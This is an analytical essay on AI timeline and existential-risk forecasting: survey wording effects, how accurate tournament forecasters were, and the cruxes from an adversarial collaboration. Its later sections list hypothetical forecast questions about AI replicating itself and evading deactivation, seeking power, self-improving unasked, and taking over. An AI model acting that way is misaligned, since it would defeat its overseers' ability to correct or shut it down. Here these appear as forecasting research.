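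The gap also appears in the individual answers, which Tom Adamczewski analysed for AI Impacts. When respondents were asked for the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years away. When the question was the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only for 40 years. Wording also mattered for a much more familiar milestone, the automation of a retail salesperson's job. Under the fixed-years wording, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043, which was later than about 85% of the answers given when the question asked for a year.

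### Asking about tasks or occupations

The second experiment changes how the machines are described. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which requires machines to outdo human workers at every *task*, while others forecast the full automation of labour, which requires the same for every *occupation*. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that meet the first definition should also meet the second, or come close.

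The forecasts were nevertheless 69 years apart in 2023, with HLMI at 2047 and full automation at 2116. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the organisers told both groups to consider only what would be feasible.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other respondents first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a very hard case may have pushed their dates later. It may also have made their answers more careful, since full automation includes even the last occupation.

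A third method gives a date closer to the HLMI forecast. The organisers asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But progress in one research area may be a poor guide to when the hardest jobs will be automated.

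The HLMI date gets more attention than the date for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found six that gave only the HLMI date, one that gave both, and none that gave only the date for full automation. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers, which with his preferred method puts the 50% date at 2073. Pooling discourages people from picking whichever date they like, but it does not help researchers decide whether a particular respondent has a short timeline.

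### One person under four wordings

Each respondent saw only one wording of each question, so showing the effect on a single person requires a hypothetical respondent. Suppose that Clara took the survey in 2023 and that, whichever wording she saw, her forecast would be earlier than those of about 85% of the people who saw the same wording. We can then work out her forecast under each wording from the answers AI Impacts published.

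| Wording | Clara's answer | Year she reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, fixed probabilities | 50% in 7 years | 2030 |
| All tasks, fixed years | 50% within 10 years | 2033 |
| All occupations, fixed probabilities | 50% in 20 years | 2043 |
| All occupations, fixed years | 30% within 20 years, 60% within 50 | About 2063 |

The last date assumes that her probability rises steadily between the two years she was asked about. With the 2030 cut-off that Epoch AI used for the AI Digest survey, Clara has a short timeline under the first wording but not under the other three. Her position relative to her colleagues is the same under all four wordings.

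The question's wording also changes how many people count as having short timelines. If a short timeline means at least a 50% chance by 2043, at least half of the 2023 respondents qualify when they forecast all tasks under the fixed-probabilities wording, but at most 15% qualify when they forecast all occupations under the fixed-years wording.

### What this means for studies that form groups

Whether a person's forecast falls before a cut-off such as 2030 can therefore depend on how the question is worded. The AI Digest survey asked for a year and asked about tasks, and both choices produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts experiments. A different question might have moved some of the early group past 2030. The effect may be smaller for the AI Digest respondents, who had probably thought more about timelines than the average conference author.

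If wording shifts everyone's dates but keeps people in the same order, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the earliest half of the panel with the latest half. But if it shifts some people's dates much more than others', some people will end up in the wrong half. The AI Impacts surveys don't show which of these happens, because no respondent answered the same question under both wordings.

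Sorting some people into the wrong group makes the two groups look more alike than they are. For example, the true difference in accuracy between people with early and late timelines might be 0.20 standard deviations, but a fifth of each group might belong in the other. If the misplaced people are as accurate, on average, as the rest of their true group, each measured average is 80% one group's true average and 20% the other's, so the measured difference is only (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.20 = 0.12. A study could therefore miss a real difference because of the question it used to sort people. Asking each person for both a year and a probability, with other questions in between, would show how many people change groups between the two wordings.

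Fitted curves are a further problem for cut-offs based on small probabilities. To get a full timeline from three answers, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters that often can't pass through all three points. In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors barely affect the panel's combined forecast, but they could put individuals in the wrong group if a study used the fitted curves to select everyone with at least a 10% chance by some year.

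### How accurate were the milestone forecasts?

HLMI forecasts can't be fully scored yet, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 panels' median forecasts for the same 32 milestones against the state of AI in 2023.

The 2016 panel did well by his count. Six milestones arrived before the panel's median dates, and six arrived later or were overdue. The panel expected AI to write a good history essay in 2023, and he judges that it did.

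The 2022 panel's forecasts looked much less accurate. Nine milestones had been met by 2023, all before the panel's median date, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which the panel expected AI to reach the milestones also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

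The nine-to-nothing result partly reflects when he did the grading. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early in 2023. A fairer test is to count how many of all 32 milestones arrived before the year by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of arriving. A well-calibrated panel should see about three, and eight already had. That still suggests the panel underestimated the pace of progress, though the evidence is weaker than eight independent misses would be, because one product met several milestones at once.

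AI had also reached some of the nine milestones before the survey. Alexander dates its success at professional poker to 2019, yet the 2022 panel expected it in 2027. The organisers had kept these milestones so that the questions would match those of 2016. Respondents may not have known about the poker result, or they may have assumed a question about the future must mean something harder.

### Deciding when a milestone was met

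Alexander calls his grading "hard and subjective", and his grades are inconsistent in places. When grading the 2016 forecasts, he counts two milestones as met by 2022: transcribing speech as well as a human, and building a 3D scene from a video. But he marks both as not yet met when grading the 2022 forecasts. Without them, the 2016 panel's record changes from six early and six late to four early and six late.

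Alexander and 80,000 Hours agree that the 2022 panel's forecast for when AI would write simple Python code was too late, but they disagree on how late. Alexander says that AI could do this in 2021 and that the panel expected it in 2025. 80,000 Hours gives a forecast date about two years later than that.

The survey's definition of feasibility makes late milestones hard to grade. In the 2023 version, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. Alexander counts the 2016 forecast for the video game Angry Birds as a miss because AI had not beaten the best players by 2023. Under the feasibility definition, the forecast could still have been right, because the leading labs may not have seriously tried. A grader who waits for a public demonstration will count more forecasts as too early than one who asks what labs could have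 done.

The difference between the two panels may not reflect a change in skill. Alexander suggests that researchers tend to give a number of years that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of a task, whatever the current date. In the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone forecast moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in older forecasts, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, although the data are limited. The HLMI forecasts do not fit this pattern well, since the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

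Grace and colleagues are cautious about the panel's accuracy. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong on many questions, and small changes in wording change even the average answer. The researchers note, however, that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate.

### Early and late respondents

Alexander grades each panel's median forecast. He does not score respondents with early and late HLMI dates separately, and neither do Grace and colleagues in their main analysis. The milestone results therefore can't show whether people with short timelines were more accurate. Given the 2022 panel's errors, respondents who expected the milestones sooner would have scored better, but they may not be the same people who expected HLMI sooner.

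The anonymised 2023 answers are public, so researchers could make the comparison. They would have to rank people separately within each wording, or the early group would consist mostly of people who were asked for a year. They would also have little data per person, because each respondent forecast only four tasks. About 250 people forecast each task, and 62% of the panel received the HLMI question. Splitting the people who answered both by wording, and then into early and late halves, would leave roughly 40 people per group for each task.

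The 2016 survey allows an earlier test because its fixed-years respondents gave the chance that AI would reach each milestone by 2026. Once that year ends, researchers can calculate Brier scores for those forecasts if they can agree on which milestones AI has met.

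## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: near-term accuracy and long-term belief

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked each participant far more questions than AI Impacts, which asks thousands of researchers a few questions each. From June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast threats that could kill much or all of humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They also forecast many smaller developments over the next two or three years. Since the same people answered both kinds of question, the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute could later check whether short-term accuracy was related to long-term views.

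### Four months of forecasting and debate

The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters for their past accuracy and 80 experts for their work on the risks in question. They did not select anyone for having a short or long AI timeline. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also lists 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so the superforecasters must be the larger group.

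Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put them in online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate. That report gives the number of questions as 59, while the institute gives it as 172. The institute probably counted each date separately, since many questions asked for forecasts for several years. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

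Organisers cannot reward people for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the prize. Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* that most of the prize money was instead for persuading others, correctly forecasting intermediate events such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would forecast, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

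By the end of the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate changed neither group's forecasts much.

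These experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. Readers discussing Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited these figures from the tournament's working paper.

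### People most and least concerned about AI

The organisers also grouped participants by how much risk they saw from AI, regardless of whether they were experts or superforecasters, and compared the forecasts of the most and least concerned. The working paper, as quoted by one of those readers, reports "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the two groups, even though extinction from AI was the biggest long-run disagreement in the tournament.

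This divides people by their views on risk, which only partly overlaps with dividing them by timelines. Suppose Dev gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040, but only a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity. His probability of extinction from AI is about 0.9%. Emma gives only a 30% chance of AGI by 2100, but a 20% chance that it would wipe out humanity, so her probability is 6%. A study that sorts people by concern would class Emma as concerned and Dev as sceptical, even though Dev has the shorter timeline.

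Worry about AI may also come from a more general outlook. Participants who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war too. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggests in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, many people in the most concerned group were worried about catastrophic risks in general and did not necessarily expect fast AI progress.

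Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among the participants most convinced of AI risk, whose forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. But the pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will seem ordinary until it reaches some threshold of ability. Someone who believes this would make the same forecasts as a sceptic for 2024 and very different ones for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people chosen because they disagreed, to look for near-term questions on which the two sides' forecasts would differ.

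Agreement about the near term also makes it hard to tell two groups apart by their accuracy, because groups that give nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores whatever happens.

The organisers hoped that reciprocal scoring, which tests how well people predict others' forecasts, might show earlier whose long-run forecasts were reliable. The participants who did best on it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, while those most convinced of AI risk overestimated how much risk others saw. However, people can more easily predict a panel's views when they share them. More than half of this panel were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates of risk. On a panel of worried AI researchers, the same test might favour people who gave high estimates.

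### Accuracy on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* expresses the results in standard deviations and compares superforecasters with experts forecasting in their own fields.

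The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 57th. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is around the 3rd percentile.

The institute also compared participants' forecasts with those from two simple rules. A *no-change* forecast repeats the latest known value, while a *trend* forecast extends its recent rate of change. For example, if an indicator was 40 in 2021 and 44 in 2022, the no-change forecast for 2024 is 44 and the trend forecast is 52. For a question about whether a rare event will happen, the no-change forecast is effectively "no".

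Individual participants did not beat either rule. According to the institute, this was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A person who gives each of twenty such events a 5% chance will score slightly worse than a rule that gives them all zero, even if 5% was a sensible forecast.

The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. When the questions cover things that change little, forecasters who expect little change score well, whether or not they could foresee a major change. Scoring only the AI questions might have produced a different ranking, because a forecast of no change would have missed the large improvement in AI's mathematical ability described below.

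Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group did. The medians of participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. This gain was more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule.

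Medians help because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose five people forecast 20, 45, 55, 60 and 90 for a quantity that turns out to be 50. Their errors average 18, but the median forecast of 55 is only 5 too high. If the quantity turns out to be 95, all five forecasts are too low. The errors then average 41, and the median is barely better, with an error of 40. Most participants' forecasts on the AI questions were also too low.

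### Four surprises in AI

Three of the AI outcomes were scores on tests of language models. MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text. The fourth outcome was a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. This happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

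| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts' advantage is consistent, but it comes from only four closely related outcomes.

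The experts expected only modest growth in AI spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with figures that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. The superforecasters forecast that the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, while a broader group of experts that included specialists in other risks forecast $60 million. The experts' forecast was more accurate, as it matched Epoch AI's figure for current spending. But they expected spending to grow by only about 6% to 20% a year afterwards, and the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, while Epoch AI's model used a range of 34% to 91%.

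#### Why the average is not a proper score

The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% show how surprised each group was, but they are not proper scores, because forecasters can improve them by exaggerating.

Numerical questions add another problem. For the three test scores, the percentages presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved. Suppose the best system scores 70 on some test. A forecaster whose median was 70 gave a 50% chance to a score at least that high, while one who was almost sure of a score above 90 gave nearly 100%. The second forecaster was far too optimistic but gets almost twice as much credit. The threshold is the outcome itself, so nobody could have written the question that way in advance.

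Here the flaw probably does not change which group comes out ahead. If that reading of the percentages is right, every outcome was above both groups' medians, so higher forecasts were generally closer to the truth. Treating the four outcomes as yes-or-no events and the group probabilities as single forecasts also gives the experts the better scores:

Average Brier score: 0.58 for the experts, 0.82 for the superforecasters

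Average logarithmic score: 1.55 for the experts, 2.60 for the superforecasters

Lower is better for both, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. These scores still use thresholds set by the outcomes, so they are only a rough check. A quantile loss on the original numerical forecasts would measure the experts' advantage more fairly.

#### How the groups could still tie overall

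Four outcomes are only about a tenth of the 38 questions. If the experts beat the superforecasters by half a standard deviation on each of those four, they would need to do only about 0.06 standard deviations worse on each of the other 34 for the two groups' overall scores to be equal.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

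On both the climate technology questions and the AI tests, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The institute scored experts within their own fields, so different people produced the two results. The overall parity between experts and superforecasters is therefore poor evidence about AI specialists, who may have outperformed superforecasters on AI while climate specialists did worse on climate.

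The AI results are a better guide than the overall tie to whose AI forecasts to trust. But there are so few of these results that one year of disappointing progress in language models could have reversed the ranking.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute then tested whether participants who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in the groups' median risk forecasts. A consistent pattern would have been some reason to trust the more accurate participants' view of long-term risk.

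With 169 people, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and belief. Even if the two were unrelated, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between −0.15 and +0.15.

Luck in the accuracy scores would hide a stronger one. Suppose that only 40% of the variation in participants' scores comes from lasting skill and the rest comes from which outcomes happened to occur. A true correlation of 0.24 between skill and belief would then appear as:

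0.24 × √0.4 ≈ 0.15

Most of the accuracy score also has little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the four AI outcomes above and mentions other indicators of AI progress, but the 38 questions also cover weapons and climate technology. A participant who foresaw the jump in AI test scores but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen could get an average score. If people who are optimistic about one technology tend to be optimistic about others, such errors would make any link between accuracy on AI and beliefs about it harder to detect.

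The agreement on the 45 shorter-run indicators probably also contributed to the near-zero correlation. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Above all, the institute compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, not with AI timelines. This comparison would group people who have short timelines but little fear of extinction with people who think AGI is centuries away. Accuracy could therefore be related to timelines even if it were unrelated to beliefs about risk.

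A more direct test would compare participants' scores on the AI questions with the dates they gave for advanced AI. However, only about 55 to 58 participants gave such dates. In a group that small, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.26 in either direction, so the test would detect only a fairly strong relationship.

### Timelines in the tournament

For the question about dates, forecasters predicted when the public would first know of a single AI system that met four criteria. It had to answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, learn an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play, and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human. This is a much lower bar than HLMI, since a system could meet all four without being able to do most jobs.

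Rose Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. The nine AI specialists who gave a date also had a median of 2046, and the lower end of their 90% ranges was typically 2029. Under Epoch AI's 2030 cut-off for the AI Digest survey, the typical superforecaster and the typical expert would both have late timelines, even though the question described a less capable machine.

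One team reported that a few of its members had median forecasts of advanced AI within a decade. The team disagreed mainly about how much weight to give recent progress. Members with short timelines expected the rapid improvements of the previous year or two to continue, while the others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to anticipate obstacles. Other teams disagreed about whether AGI would come from larger models and more computing power or would require new ideas.

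Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that many other superforecasters suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. The 2025 results count against that suspicion for language-model tests. They do not show whether the people with the shortest timelines were right about when advanced AI would arrive, and the institute's results do not include a separate accuracy score for that group.

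#### AGI by 2030

The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would say that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 or 2100. This resembles a panel-vote question with only one voter. The question avoids a complicated definition of AGI, but participants had to forecast both the technology and what Bostrom would say about it.

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
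|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The institute highlights the contrast between 1% and 9% for 2030, but the 9% comes from only five people. The median of five answers is the third highest, so it depends heavily on who answered. If the five were a random sample of AI experts, there would be about a 6% chance (2 × 0.5⁵) that all their answers fell on the same side of the true median, so a confidence interval of roughly 95% would have to run from the lowest answer to the highest. Including experts from other fields lowers the median to 3%.

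These five may have been unusual. In a survey run after the tournament, from November 2022 to February 2023, 23 AI experts gave a median 20% chance of AGI by 2070, less than half the 46% that the five had given for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. The survey used a stricter definition of AGI, AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. That could explain much of the difference, but the larger group may also have had longer timelines.

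The superforecasters' median in the same survey was 13% by 2070, also lower than the 20.5% they had given for 2050. As in the AI Impacts surveys, forecasts seem to depend heavily on how the machine is described, although here a different set of people answered each question.

The outcome of the 2030 question will be only weak evidence of which group forecast better. If Bostrom does not affirm AGI by 2030, forecasts of 1% and 9% will get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.008, which are almost identical. If he does, they will get 0.98 and 0.83, which are both very poor.

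Other questions due in 2030 cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of adults in wealthy countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US economic output that comes from software and information services. The answers may show whether participants who expected fast AI progress also foresaw its economic effects, but many things besides AI affect these figures.

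## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: participants chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The 2022 tournament had lacked near-term questions that would separate people worried about AI from sceptics, and the institute wanted to find some. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

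### Eleven people on each side

The organisers selected participants by their views on risk, not by their timelines. For the sceptical group, they invited people who in the tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and who had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, they looked for domain experts they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

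Participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants over the course of the project and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the growing political response to AI risk that spring rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

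The cut-offs were approximate. In their first forecasts, three concerned participants gave 10% or less and two sceptics gave more than 1%. The least worried member of the concerned group gave 4%, just above the most worried sceptic's 3%.

### How far their timelines differed

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
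| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is a lower bar than HLMI. "Severe harm" covers extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

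The two groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, so the sceptics did not think such AI was impossible or centuries away. The survey had no question about powerful AI by any earlier year, so the two groups may still have had different timelines.

The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before businesses adopted the technology. Three of the eleven answered "never" to the question about AI displacing humans. Many sceptics were also more worried than that label suggests, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

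The concerned group did not consistently expect faster progress by 2030 either. Its median member gave a 65% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by then, while the median sceptic gave 70%. The sceptics also gave AI a higher chance of solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems (20% against 10%). It would therefore be a mistake to call the concerned participants a short-timeline group, although they expected AI to take over from humans much sooner than the sceptics did.

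### What choosing opponents gains and costs

Choosing participants because they disagree produces a very clear contrast in beliefs about risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's initial median probability of existential catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics'. In the earlier tournament, the median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

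Eleven people per group are enough to establish that contrast. If each group were a random sample of people like its members, the range from its third-lowest to its third-highest answer would contain the true median about 93% of the time. That range is 10% to 35% for the concerned group and 0.05% to 0.5% for the sceptics, so the two ranges are far apart.

Small groups are a bigger problem for ranking the near-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of eleven at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the rankings. The sceptics' most informative question ranked above each of the others in only about 75% of these draws, and the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

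The two groups also differed in profession as well as belief. Everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. If the concerned group turns out to be more accurate about 2030, the reason could be its view of risk, its knowledge of AI, or both. A cleaner design would have recruited equal numbers of concerned and sceptical people from each profession. The groups also spent different amounts of time on the project, with a median of 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for concerned participants.

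Selecting for disagreement also makes it harder to interpret the lack of persuasion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one superforecaster argued that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and still find it weak, its supporters should trust it less. A participant objected that the organisers had picked these sceptics because they already disagreed, so their reaction was poor evidence of how a typical superforecaster would respond. One of the two sceptical domain experts replied that the result was still informative, because closer study could have revealed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points.

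### Measuring what a crux is worth

A *crux* in this study is a near-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100. An event that would greatly raise everyone's forecast is still a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen, so the measure has to weight each change by its probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says her forecast would rise to 28% if it did. Her forecast if it did not, x, follows from the other three numbers:

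0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × x, so x ≈ 0.157

To measure the change from an old forecast p to a new forecast q, the researchers calculate how much the new one improves her expected logarithmic score if q is the right probability:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For Alice, D is 0.0184 if the answer is Yes and 0.0061 if it is No. The *value of information* is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

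0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0104

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500 to her, the most any question could be worth. This crux is worth about 2.1% of that perfect answer. By the same measure, the median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3% of a perfect answer and the median sceptic's 9.5%.

A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. The researchers therefore used a separate measure, the *value of discrimination*, which is the expected fall in disagreement between two people once the question resolves. They calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

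### One point of a 23-point gap

One of the strongest questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The pair with the median result on this question were "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", from the concerned group.

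| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two chances of Yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap after the question resolves is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

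So resolving the question should narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly lower expected gap, 21.48 points, because they apply the 5.35% fall in their logarithmic measure of disagreement directly to the percentage-point gap.

That one point comes entirely from the different chances Blake and Yael give to Yes. If Yael's 31.5% is right, her forecast will stay at 22.9% on average, and the expected gap will not shrink. If Blake's 15% is right, No is more likely than Yael thinks, so her forecast will fall on average and the gap will shrink by about 1.8 points. The combined probability gives a result between the two.

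If METR found something alarming by 2030, the gap between Yael and Blake would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. The gap is still expected to narrow on average, because METR is more likely to find nothing alarming, which would make Yael somewhat less worried.

### Questions due by 2030

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes. Participants spent around ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four, three of which were due to resolve by 2030. The table shows some of the main questions, with each group's median chance of Yes and its median forecast of catastrophe if the answer is Yes. The groups' starting median forecasts of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

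| By 2030 | Chance of Yes: concerned | Chance of Yes: sceptical | Risk if Yes: concerned | Risk if Yes: sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Computing power needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
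| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives at least 5% to AI catastrophe | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
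| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

The most informative question due by 2030 for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Concerned participants would become much less worried if well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, did too. The median sceptic would not react, so this question was expected to push the groups further apart. The answer will show whose opinion each side trusts, but it won't independently measure AI itself.

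Most of these questions cannot resolve No until around 2030, and a few cannot resolve either way before then, such as the superforecaster question, which depends on a new survey in 2030. Others could already have resolved Yes by October 2026, but several require someone to judge whether an event qualifies. If an AI company announced that its model had solved one of the mathematical problems, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to agree that AI had identified the key pieces of the solution. In the question about disabling a power-seeking system, hacking counts as seeking power, but it is unclear whether temporarily pausing the system would count as disabling it.

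Any score calculated now would also be biased, because nearly all the questions that resolve before their deadlines will resolve Yes. This favours whoever gave higher probabilities, which on most of these questions was the concerned group. A fair comparison over the full set is still more than three years away.

### Disputes over the wording

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected. He argued that AI systems could take control of the world's resources while the economy grew and many humans survived. The organisers replied that they had tried a broader definition but found no satisfactory criteria for resolving it, and that their concerned advisers thought the narrower one covered enough. They had also asked participants for the chance that more than 60% of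 humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the sceptics, so the two groups still disagreed widely about a less extreme outcome.

The same reader asked whether AI would count as displacing humans if people chose to follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems, or gradually merged with machines. The organisers agreed that the forecasting question was "highly imperfect" and that it allowed for good outcomes. They still thought the groups' medians of 2045 and 2450 showed a real difference in expectations, and said they wished they had asked about superintelligence directly.

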